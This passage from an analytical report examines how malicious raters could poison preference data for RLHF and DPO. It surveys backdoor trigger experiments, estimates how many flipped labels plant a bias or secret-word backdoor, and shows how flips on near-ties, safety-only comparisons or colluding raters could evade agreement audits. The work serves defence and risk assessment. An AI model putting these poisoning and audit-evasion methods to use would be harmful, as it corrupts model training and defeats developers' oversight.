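If the developer took PPO prompts from another source, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the secret word would probably never appear during PPO. The reward model would still give harmful answers higher scores when a prompt contained the word, but PPO would have no such prompts with which to reinforce those answers. The policy might still learn something about the trigger if it had first been trained to imitate the poisoned answers. The researchers included poisoned data in that earlier step, though they say the attack also works without it.

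The attack also needs the same person to write the prompt and label the answers. If a second rater honestly labels a prompt containing the secret word, that label trains the reward model to ignore the word. In the simple calculation from the first section, the order reverses only if more than half of the labels on such prompts are flipped. Giving all these prompts to other raters would therefore make the attacker's own prompts work against the trigger.

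The experiment used a finished dataset with answers from Anthropic's models, so the simulated attacker could not adapt to the model under attack. A real rater might find prompts on which that model was especially likely to write something harmful. Rando and Tramèr say the attack could behave differently in a project that collects labels as the model trains, so 5% may not be the minimum there.

### A trigger that honest prompts already contain

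Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary word as the trigger, using a version of RankPoison that flips labels only on questions containing "How" to make answers to those questions longer. They changed one setting of the attack for this experiment and apparently kept the poisoning rate at 5%, or about 16,500 comparisons if they used the full dataset. For comparison, they also flipped randomly chosen labels among the suitable "How" questions.

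| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions with "How"** | | | |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 65.3 | 67.1 | 80.8 |
| Longer answer than the clean model's | – | 45.9% | 70.2% |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| **Questions without "How"** | | | |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 43.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
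| Average answer length, in tokens | 62.3 | 61.3 | 71.1 |
| Longer answer than the clean model's | – | 37.6% | 54.4% |
| Harmful answers | 8.5% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

Random flips changed the reward model almost as much as RankPoison did, but had little effect on the length of the policy's answers. An auditor who looked only at the reward model would have expected both attacks to work.

The effect also spread beyond the trigger. On questions without "How", RankPoison hardly changed the reward model's preference for length, yet the policy's answers became 14% longer and the share of harmful answers rose by about two-thirds. Ordinary safety tests could therefore expose a rater who used such a trigger, even if tests of the reward model looked normal.

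This attack used far more flips than the secret-word attack, partly because honest raters also label "How" questions. These questions made up less than a quarter of the dataset, or fewer than 82,500 comparisons, so 16,500 flips would be at least 20% of them. The two experiments had different goals, and Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of flips that would work with a trigger. But a rater limited to common words has to compete with honest raters' labels, which a rater with a private word avoids.

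### Triggers in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so it may lack the obstacle that protected the policy in PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using the same Anthropic comparisons and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that DPO can learn a harmful backdoor when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, compared with 4–5% for PPO.

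This lower number depends on which comparisons are corrupted. The researchers first trained a clean model on the whole dataset, then corrupted the comparisons on which it most strongly favoured the honest winner. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts were.

| Corrupted comparisons | Random, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
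|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 43) | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (about 212) | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% (about 430) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the data, 212 selected comparisons had about the same effect as 1,700 random ones. After two passes, the selected comparisons had almost no effect. Randomly chosen comparisons had little effect when they made up less than 4% of the data, which is close to the threshold that Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. So these results do not show that DPO is much easier to attack than PPO for a rater who corrupts whatever arrives in the queue.

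Such a rater would have difficulty choosing which comparisons to corrupt without the whole dataset or a clean copy of the model. A substitute model might not help. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2's most influential comparisons had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, and that Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%.

In the same study, poisoning the model was harder without a trigger. The attacker had to corrupt about 25% of the dataset, or more than 10,000 selected comparisons, to match the effect of corrupting a random half of it. A lower β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made the model easier to poison.

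In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the secret-word attack to DPO and three related methods, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questioned whether they are robust. With Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's data, Fu et al.'s attack lowered scores for helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 22.7 under IPO, the most resistant of the five methods they tested.

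### The same rate on 21 models

PoisonBench shows more broadly how much success can vary at one poisoning rate. Fu et al. trained 21 models with DPO and used a short, ordinary question as the trigger. In one attack, they corrupted 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by having GPT-4o-mini add a mention of a chosen target to the winning answer. The four targets were Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration.

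On average across these targets, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. With Tesla as the target, changing only the trigger raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 5% to 97%. Trigger phrases that looked out of place in a prompt tended to work best, though an auditor would be more likely to notice them.

A second attack is closer to what a rater who controls the prompt could do. The researchers added the trigger to 3,098 prompts, 5% of the public dataset UltraFeedback, and swapped the labels to favour answers that were worse in one respect. On triggered prompts, scores for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while scores for honesty never fell by more than 12. An attacker may therefore need many more comparisons for some goals than for others.

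In the attacks that planted a name, success rose steeply with the poisoning rate. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, Fu et al. fitted the equation

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. The equation gives a frequency of 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. A successful test at 5% therefore says little about what a single rater could do at 0.2%.

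Models can also respond to triggers that were never in the poisoned data. In another test, Fu et al. stated the current year in every prompt and corrupted only the comparisons dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 when the stated year was 2022 or 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which were not in the training data. An auditor who blocked only the exact trigger might leave related ones working.

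### Learning a preference without acting on it

A newer DPO experiment found a gap similar to the one between the reward model and the policy. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) corrupted 10% of a set of Anthropic's comparisons. When a prompt was about AI, the winning answer expressed a negative view of AI and the losing answer gave similar information without that view.

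| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the model gives the negative answer a higher probability, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly on the training pairs but rarely acted on it when answering new prompts. The researchers suggest this happens because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. If training halves the winning answer's probability and cuts the losing answer's to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to write the winning answer.

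Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, has no such gap. In the main BenchDoor experiments, it produced success rates of 82% to 100% with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, although the tasks were different. The DPO results come from one run per model, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly chance. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also found a small effect with DPO, in an attack that used no trigger. With 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000, the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

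### Whether the count or the share matters

Collecting more comparisons can protect a model from an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, but not from one that needs a fixed number of corrupted comparisons. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their test with two passes of PPO that the share matters more than the number. Two passes at a rate of 3% expose the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker at 3%.

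That test does not settle the question. The reward model in the 3% case was less corrupted (its accuracy on triggered prompts was 38.2%, compared with 28.2%), so the weaker backdoor may have come from weaker rewards. The dataset was also the same size in both cases, so the count and the share rose together. None of the other triggered preference experiments described here held the number of corrupted comparisons fixed while adding clean ones, so they have the same limitation.

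A small model shows how either answer could be right. Suppose that the reward model scores a harmless answer above a harmful one by a margin a on clean prompts, and by a − b on prompts with a trigger. Clean comparisons determine a but have no direct effect on b, because they do not contain the trigger. Each of k corrupted comparisons pushes b upward with a force of σ(a − b), and a penalty pulls it back towards zero with a force of λb. Training settles where

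k σ(a − b) = λb.

The harmful answer scores higher once b exceeds a. At b = a, the left side equals k/2, so the attacker needs

k > 2λa.

The number of clean comparisons does not appear in this condition. With a = 1 and λ = 100, the attacker needs just over 200 corrupted comparisons, whether the dataset contains 20,000 or 200,000.

If training averages the loss over all N comparisons but keeps the penalty fixed, the force from the corrupted comparisons is divided by N. The condition becomes k/N > 2λa, so the outcome now depends on the share of comparisons that are corrupted. With λ = 0.005, the attacker again needs just over 200 in a dataset of 20,000, but just over 2,000 in a dataset of 200,000.

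Real training often limits b by stopping early, which has much the same effect. If a developer makes one pass over the data in small batches, each corrupted comparison contributes to one update, however many clean comparisons the dataset contains. If the developer instead makes a fixed number of updates, each averaged over the whole dataset, adding clean data reduces the corrupted comparisons' share of every update.

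### Evidence from other kinds of training

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

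Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more ordinary instructions hardly affected it. However, they always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests paired with refusals. The extra clean data was about harmless subjects, so they did not test what happens when a developer adds many more examples of safe behaviour.

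*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. The share showed no steady relationship with success. The clean examples did stop the model from misbehaving when the trigger was absent.

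The number needed differs widely between behaviours. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), fine-tuned models learned to begin almost every answer to a triggered prompt with "Sure" after 20 to 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. In one case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training text, were not enough. The trigger worked on only about 1% of prompts after later training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, it worked on 20% to 24% of prompts. We can't assume that a count that works for gibberish or a single word will also work for a more complicated behaviour.

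Adding clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor alone could do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains the trigger, the data doesn't show whether the bad behaviour depends on the trigger or on something else about the task. Clean examples resolve this by showing the same task without the trigger or the bad behaviour. A camouflaged rater's honest work on similar prompts might therefore strengthen the attack as well as hide it.

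An attack's success depends on which examples the attacker poisons, not just on their number or share. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with the same clean data and number of poisoned examples, changing only which examples they poisoned. Across three backdoors, success ranged from 3% to 80%. In one case, a set of three examples succeeded 33% of the time, and adding a fourth raised this to 76%. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

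The datasets were tiny, with at most nine poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones, and the models learned to copy answers instead of comparing them. Finding the strongest sets also took hundreds of training runs or more, which a rater could not carry out. But the range shows why a developer should not conclude that a given number of poisoned examples is always safe because one random set of that size failed to plant a trigger.

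Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the clean data while keeping the poisoned examples they had selected. The attack's success fell to 0% when each update used the whole dataset, but reached up to 71% in individual runs with small batches. This fits the calculation above, in which the training procedure determines whether clean data dilutes an attack. Developers usually train large models in small batches, so they should not count on dilution to protect a reward model.

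Dilution may protect the policy more than the reward model. The number of triggered prompts used in PPO depends on their share of the prompts and on the total number used. If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons, with the same number corrupted, but runs PPO on the same number of randomly drawn prompts, the policy trains on only about a tenth as many triggered ones. A fixed number of corrupted comparisons could then corrupt the reward model without planting the trigger in the policy.

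In a dataset of a million comparisons, Rando and Tramèr's thresholds would rise to 5,000 corrupted comparisons for the reward model and 50,000 for the policy if only the share matters. If only the count matters, they would stay at about 212 and 2,100. Evidence from other kinds of training makes the threshold of about 212 plausible for the reward model, so an auditor should plan for that number until someone tests this on preference data.

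Agreement weighting could further lower the number of corrupted comparisons needed. Under the steepest scheme described earlier, a trusted rater's label can have about 3.5 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the small model, the attacker needs a certain total weight of corrupted labels, so about 60 comparisons from a trusted rater could have the same effect as 212 from an ordinary one. No published experiment has tested this, but honest raters could not outvote the corrupted labels if they never saw a prompt with the trigger.

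## How much agreement a rater loses by flipping labels

The experiments on biases and triggers measured how much corrupted data it takes to change a model, but not whether the raters who produced that data would still pass an agreement check. No published study appears to connect the two. A simple calculation can, but nobody has tested its results on real raters.

### The cost of a flip

Suppose a developer gives some of a rater's comparisons to a second person, and counts how often the two agree. For each comparison, most people would prefer one of the answers. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen peer picks this majority answer. A rater who also picks it matches the peer with probability p, and a rater who flips the label matches the peer with probability 1 − p. The flip therefore costs

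p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

in expected agreement. A rater who flips a share f of their comparisons lowers their agreement rate by

f(2p − 1),

where p is the average for the comparisons they flip. The table gives this loss in percentage points.

| Share of labels flipped | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 40 |

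Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is 0.6 at a margin of about 0.4 and 0.9 at a margin of about 2.2. A rater who flips a fifth of their labels loses four times as much agreement at the larger margin.

These losses are relative to a rater who always picks the majority answer, which honest raters don't do. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies that each picked the majority answer about 84% of the time. They differed from the majority on the other 16% by mistake or because their tastes differed. A malicious rater who could always predict the majority answer could choose which 16% of labels to flip and still have the average agreement rate. If only 90% of those predictions were right, the rater could still flip about 8%.

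### What an audit can detect

An agreement rate estimated from a limited number of comparisons varies by chance. If the true rate is a and the developer checks n labels, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n ).

For a rater with 73% agreement on 100 labels, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. Those numbers are realistic. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that browsed the web to answer questions, reports that the researchers completed around 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every contractor. The contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

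With 1,000 labels, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The table shows the chance that a developer flags a rater at two possible cutoffs. Both malicious raters flip 20% of their labels, one on near-ties (p = 0.6) and the other on clear cases (p = 0.9).

| Labels checked | Cutoff, in points below 73% | Honest rater | Flips near-ties | Flips clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 (two standard errors) | 2.3% | 15% | 92% |
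| 1,000 | 2.8 (two standard errors) | 2.3% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 13.4 (three standard errors) | 0.13% | 2% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 (three standard errors) | 0.13% | 43% | Nearly 100% |

The looser cutoff is likely to flag honest raters when a developer tests many people. Among 40 honest raters, it flags about one on average and has a 60% chance of flagging at least one. It would flag about five of the 227 raters in MultiPref if all of them were honest. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 40 honest raters to 5%, the developer needs the stricter cutoff, which misses the near-tie flipper more than half the time even with 1,000 labels.

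In practice, honest raters also differ in how often they agree with others, and more checking does not remove those differences. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement rates from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each MultiPref rater was and found that most were reliable, but it gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable minority.

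Suppose honest raters' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer flags anyone more than two standard deviations below the average observed rate. The developer then has an 8% chance of catching the rater who flips near-ties with 100 labels and an 11% chance with 1,000. The developer could do better by comparing each rater's work with their earlier work, but only if the rater started out honest.

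Large audits also take a lot of contractors' time. WebGPT's comparisons took around ten minutes each, so 100 shared comparisons took each contractor nearly 17 hours, and 1,000 would have taken about 167 hours.

The usual advice on control questions, which have known answers, leads to much smaller audits. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied how many control questions a developer needs when combining people's numerical estimates, such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives their rule of thumb as the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A rater with 1,000 labels would therefore answer about 32 control questions, and the standard error at 73% agreement would be 7.8 points.

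*Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated the selection of workers with only ten control questions each, which would give a standard error of 14 points. Its selection method did better when it penalised workers whose reliability estimates were noisy. Catching a camouflaged rater requires a much more precise estimate of each person's reliability than these methods need, because they aim for accurate combined answers.

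Giving each shared comparison to more people allows more of each rater's labels to be checked against other people's. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each. If that means 5% of distinct tasks, and each remaining task had one labeler, about a third of all labels were on shared tasks. With 10,000 tasks and 40 labelers, about 125 of each person's labels could be checked.

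The developer can also compare each label with the majority of the other nine. At p = 0.6, that majority picks the more popular answer 73% of the time, so a rater who flips 20% of their labels on near-ties loses 9.3 points of agreement instead of 4. On clear cases, the loss rises from 16 points to 20. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found a similar benefit with fewer people. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, although the project usually collected only one label per comparison.

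### From a poisoning rate to a number of raters

The poisoning rates in the experiments become easier to judge as numbers of people. If every malicious rater labels the same share of the data,

number of raters = target poisoning rate / (share of the data per rater × f).

If 40 raters divide the work equally, each labels 2.5% of the data. A rater who flips 20% of their labels corrupts 0.5% of the data, the rate at which the secret-word attack corrupted a reward model. That attack also affected the policy at a rate of 5%, which would take ten such raters, or two who flip every label. In a pool with 73% agreement, those two would match their peers only 27% of the time, so even a small audit would probably catch them.

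A larger pool of raters gives each person less influence, but only if the work is spread evenly. In WebGPT, the top five of 56 contractors provided around half the data. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 workers to provoke harmful answers from its models, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that PKU-SafeRLHF had only 28 annotators. Its own dataset, Community Alignment, used 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

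The next table assumes that each malicious rater flips 20% of their labels. For the prolific groups, it uses the group's average share and assumes that comparisons were distributed like the rest of the work.

| Pool | Share of data per rater | Corrupted by one rater | Raters needed for 0.5% | Raters needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, top 5 contractors | 10% | 2% | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's early collection, about 20 prolific workers | 4% | 0.8% | 1 | 7 |
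| PKU-SafeRLHF, 28 equal raters | 3.6% | 0.7% | 1 | 7 |
| 40 equal raters | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic's red team, about 50 prolific workers | 1.6% | 0.32% | 2 | 16 |
| MultiPref, 227 equal raters | 0.44% | 0.09% | 6 | 57 |
| Anthropic's red team, 324 equal workers | 0.31% | 0.06% | 9 | 81 |
| Community Alignment, 3,603 equal raters | 0.03% | 0.006% | 91 | 901 |

Because the work was unevenly divided among Anthropic's red team, flipping 5% of the labels would take 16 people rather than 81. A contractor who labeled a tenth of the WebGPT data could flip 0.5% of all the labels alone by flipping one in twenty of their own. That would lower their agreement by 4 points on clear cases and 1 point on near-ties, both less than the standard error of the audit with 100 shared comparisons. Prolific raters have more labels to check, but this does not help a developer who audits everyone on the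 same fixed set.

Wang and colleagues' attack made answers longer by poisoning 3% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Under the same assumptions, five of the 28 annotators could have flipped that many labels, but they would still have needed to find suitable comparisons in their own queues.

Capping each person's workload protects more dependably than a stricter agreement cutoff. If nobody labels more than 1% of the dataset, a lone rater who flips 20% of their labels corrupts at most 0.2% of the dataset, however well they hide it. The cap doesn't prevent a person with several accounts, or a group working together, from corrupting more.

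### Near-ties are cheap, but teach some lessons poorly

An attacker who wants a general bias can often create it by flipping labels on pairs of answers that are nearly tied. In the log-linear calculation by Yang and colleagues, the margin between the two answers doesn't affect how far a flip shifts the gradient. Flipping a near-tie in favour of a much longer answer therefore pushes the model towards length as much as flipping a clear case with the same difference in length, but it lowers the rater's agreement much less.

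Near-ties of this sort seem to be common. *Diverging Preferences* found that the level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements it analysed and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Honest people disagree about length, so a rater who always favours longer answers would seem to have a strong but ordinary preference.

Such a rater would also have many comparisons to choose from. About 39% of MultiPref comparisons are disputed. If the longer answer would normally lose in half of these, the rater could flip about 20% of their labels without touching an undisputed comparison. *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of MultiPref labels are ties, and that slight preferences outnumber clear ones among the rest.

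The reward model does not discount these labels automatically. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models gave similar margins to pairs that raters disagreed on and pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every individual label. A small margin is therefore an imperfect guide to which pairs people find close. Wang and colleagues used such margins to choose their flips, so their attack could lower a rater's agreement more than the word "near-tie" suggests.

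Teaching a model to prefer harmful answers is harder to do without losing much agreement, because flipping labels on near-ties teaches the model little about harm. The attacker has to flip comparisons in which one answer is plainly worse, and honest raters usually agree on those. At p = 0.95, flipping 20% of one's labels lowers agreement by 18 percentage points.

Flipping a clear case loses a rater more agreement than flipping a contested one, but it may also do more damage. In the DPO experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues, flipping 212 clear cases did about as much damage as flipping 1,700 random comparisons. The 212 flips would lose at most 212 matches with peers. If Anthropic's comparisons are as contested as the harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails, where raters agreed 60.9% of the time, the random flips would lose about 0.47 of a match each on average, or roughly 790 in total.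 Flipping clear cases would therefore lose less agreement for about the same damage. However, a single rater could choose only from their own queue, which would contain few of the best targets.

Safety judgments may also be less clear than they seem. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, three reviewers and the person who had attempted each attack judged whether it had made the model "say something bad". Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. It rose to 0.55 for the reviewers alone. If successes and failures were equally common, the last two figures would imply a p of about 0.85 to 0.87, and a wrong verdict would reduce the rater's expected matches by 0.70 to 0.74. The reviewers judged single conversations, though, and comparing two answers could be easier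 or harder.

A developer could calculate which attack on a particular dataset loses the least agreement. The method that Kusaka and colleagues use to reduce the number of flips also works when flips have different weights. With an estimate of p for every comparison, the developer could weight each flip by 2p − 1 and search for the set with the smallest total. This would show whether a given bias is compatible with a high agreement rate, at least when the model's features stay fixed.

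Discarding contested items increases the agreement a rater loses with each remaining flip. Rizoiu and colleagues dropped every Reddit post on which fewer than five of eight workers agreed, which raised overall agreement from 0.740 to 0.804. Filtering this way requires several labels per item.

Under Dawid–Skene, a rater still loses less by flipping near-ties than by flipping clear comparisons. Huang and colleagues point out that their reliability scores account for difficulty, so they don't unfairly penalise a rater who receives many ambiguous comparisons. But this also protects a rater who flips those comparisons. If the procedure gives the more popular answer a 60% probability of being correct, a rater who picks the other answer gets 40% of the credit instead of 60%. The difference is again 2p − 1, where p is now the estimated probability.

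### When the assumptions fail

The formula applies when the audit samples a rater's work at random. A rater who can recognise the checked comparisons can answer those honestly and flip others without losing any agreement. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that workers notice and flag control questions when the pool is so small that the developer has to repeat them. A rater who recognised half of the checks would halve the expected loss, from 16 points to 8 in the clear-case example.

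Raters who write their own prompts, as in the secret-word attack, may not need to recognise anything. If nobody else labels those prompts, flips on them don't count towards the agreement rate. To count them, the developer would have to ask other people to label a random sample of finished comparisons, including some from the rater's own prompts.

The calculation also requires a consensus among raters, which Community Alignment deliberately did not seek. It told people to rely solely on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or others might value. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing repeated checks of quality or performance, such as questions with only one relevant answer. They also asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices during the main collection and removed people who pasted in the same text or seemed to use AI tools. A careful malicious rater could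 pass all of these checks, and because the project asked for personal opinions, a low agreement rate would not show that a rater was malicious.

Collusion changes this calculation the most, because a rater's accomplices are among the peers they are compared with. Suppose ten of 40 raters flip the same comparisons. For each of them, nine of the 39 peers are accomplices. On clear cases, the chance that a random peer picks the honest majority's answer falls from 0.9 to 0.69, and the agreement a rater loses by flipping 20% of their labels falls from 16 points to 7.7. On near-ties, the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.46, so each accomplice gains about 1.5 points by flipping the same share, while honest raters who pick the answer most honest raters prefer lose agreement.

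The group could coordinate without seeing one another's labels by following a common rule, such as choosing the longer answer whenever the choice is close. They could also spread the flips across more raters. Twenty raters who each flip 10% of their labels corrupt as much data as ten who each flip 20%, and each loses half as much agreement, even before counting the matching votes of accomplices.

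Comparing raters with researchers instead of with one another removes the accomplices' votes from the audit, but the amount of agreement a rater loses by flipping labels then depends on how accurate the researchers' labels are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons together. If the discussed labels are right about as often as that agreement implies, each flip lowers the rater's expected number of matches with them by about 0.95. The drop is about 0.55 when the labels come from researchers working alone on the hardest comparisons.

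## Whether corruption confined to safety comparisons escapes agreement checks

A rater who flips a fifth of their labels on clear-cut comparisons loses about 16 points of agreement. If safety comparisons are a small part of the job, a rater could reverse every safety label and lose far fewer points. Agreement on the safety comparisons would collapse, but an overall agreement rate averages those labels with all the rater's other labels.

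### How ordinary work hides safety errors

Suppose a share s of a rater's comparisons concern safety, and an honest rater would agree with a peer on a share A of them. If the rater reverses every safety label, agreement on safety falls from A to 1 − A. By the same reasoning as in the previous section, pooled agreement, calculated over all of the rater's work, falls by

s(2A − 1).

Suppose safety comparisons make up 5% of the work and honest raters agree on 95% of them. A rater who reverses every safety label lowers their safety agreement from 95% to 5%, but their pooled agreement by only 4.5 points. If they match peers on 73% of ordinary comparisons, their pooled rate falls from 74.1% to 69.6%.

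A random audit of 100 labels would contain about five safety comparisons, with a 12% chance of two or fewer. The 4.5-point loss is about equal to the audit's standard error, so a developer who flags anyone two standard errors below average would catch this rater only about 18% of the time. If honest raters differ as much as the previous section assumed, even an audit of 1,000 labels would catch the rater only about 13% of the time.

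Batch audits have the same weakness. Suppose a developer applied the BeaverTails rule (90% agreement on a 10% sample) to a mixed batch of 1,000 comparisons, 20 of which had flipped safety labels. The sample of 100 would include about two of the flipped labels, and the rule permits ten disagreements. If reviewers agreed with 92% of the other labels, the batch would pass about 60% of the time, compared with 82% without the flips. If 50 comparisons in the batch concerned safety, the rater would have corrupted 40% of them.

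High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about a rare category. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. Given these counts, they could have agreed on as many as 94.5% of all pairs, but the second person did not mark at least 58 (36%) of the 161 pairs that the first marked as harmful.

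Rizoiu and colleagues' check on posts about Brexit also pooled each worker's labels. Most of the posts were neither for nor against Brexit, and very few were for it. So a worker who mislabelled every pro-Brexit post and labelled the rest correctly would have stayed far above the 25% cutoff.

### How much of a topic one rater can control

Hiding flips does not make them effective. Take the prolific rater who labels 4,000 comparisons in a collection of 100,000. If 5% of the collection concerns safety and the developer assigns work at random, about 200 of the rater's labels are on safety. Flipping all of them corrupts only 4% of the 5,000 safety comparisons, and the honest labels would easily outweigh them. (A count of 200 is close to the 212 that corrupted a reward model with a secret word, but that attack requires control of the prompts.)

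Under the simple calculation from the first section, a reward model reverses its order for a topic only when more than half of the topic's labels are flipped. The table shows what this rater would have to do to exceed that share, again assuming that honest raters agree with each other 95% of the time.

| Topic's share of the collection | Comparisons on the topic | Flips needed for half | Share of the rater's labels | Loss of pooled agreement |
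|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 62.5% | 56 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 12.5% | 11 points |
| 0.2% | 200 | 100 | 2.5% | 2.3 points |

One rater therefore can't reverse a model's judgment on safety as a whole without being noticed, but could reverse it on a narrow topic and lose very little pooled agreement. The rater would first have to get enough comparisons on that topic, and random assignment would give them only about eight of the 200 in the last row. Raters who write their own prompts can choose the topic, and a developer who sends sensitive material to a few specialists might give one of them most of it. However, a specialist would have fewer ordinary comparisons to keep their overall agreement high.

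### Why a single reliability score carries trust across topics

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that if a developer monitors a rater by recording only whether each of their labels agrees with an expert's, the best possible test is a cutoff on the average agreement rate. But this result assumes that the rater's quality is the same across all comparisons. If safety comparisons are 5% of the work, a rater who is right 95% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 5% of the time on safety has the same average as one who is right 90.5% of the time on everything. No cutoff on the average can separate them.

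A weight based on that average has the same defect. Under the log-odds rule, 90.5% accuracy gives each vote a weight of 2.25. For the rater who reverses safety labels, the correct weights would be 2.94 on ordinary comparisons and −2.94 on safety, because labels that are wrong 95% of the time are informative if the developer reverses them. Using 2.25 everywhere slightly undervalues the rater's honest labels. It also lets each flipped safety label outvote two honest raters with 75% accuracy, whose combined weight is 2.20.

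Dawid–Skene keeps a more detailed record of each rater's errors, but it groups them by true label, not by topic. If the safer answer appears first half the time, the flipped safety labels are split evenly between the two possible labels, "first answer better" and "second answer better", and the rater's accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5% on each. To a developer reading this error table, the rater would appear slightly careless but unbiased.

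The table is more useful when the labels describe harm. In the first stage of BeaverTails, raters marked single answers as safe or unsafe, so a rater who repeatedly marked unsafe answers as safe would have had low accuracy on the unsafe ones. But if the rater did this for only one kind of harm, those errors would be averaged with correct labels on the other kinds.

*Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) objects that a reputation score reduces a person to a single dimension, when a worker with the best reputation for Java programming may know nothing about insurance. It also warns that a malicious worker can earn a good reputation legitimately to exploit later. A rater who corrupts only safety comparisons doesn't have to wait, because honest answers on ordinary comparisons keep restoring the reputation that the flipped safety labels damage.

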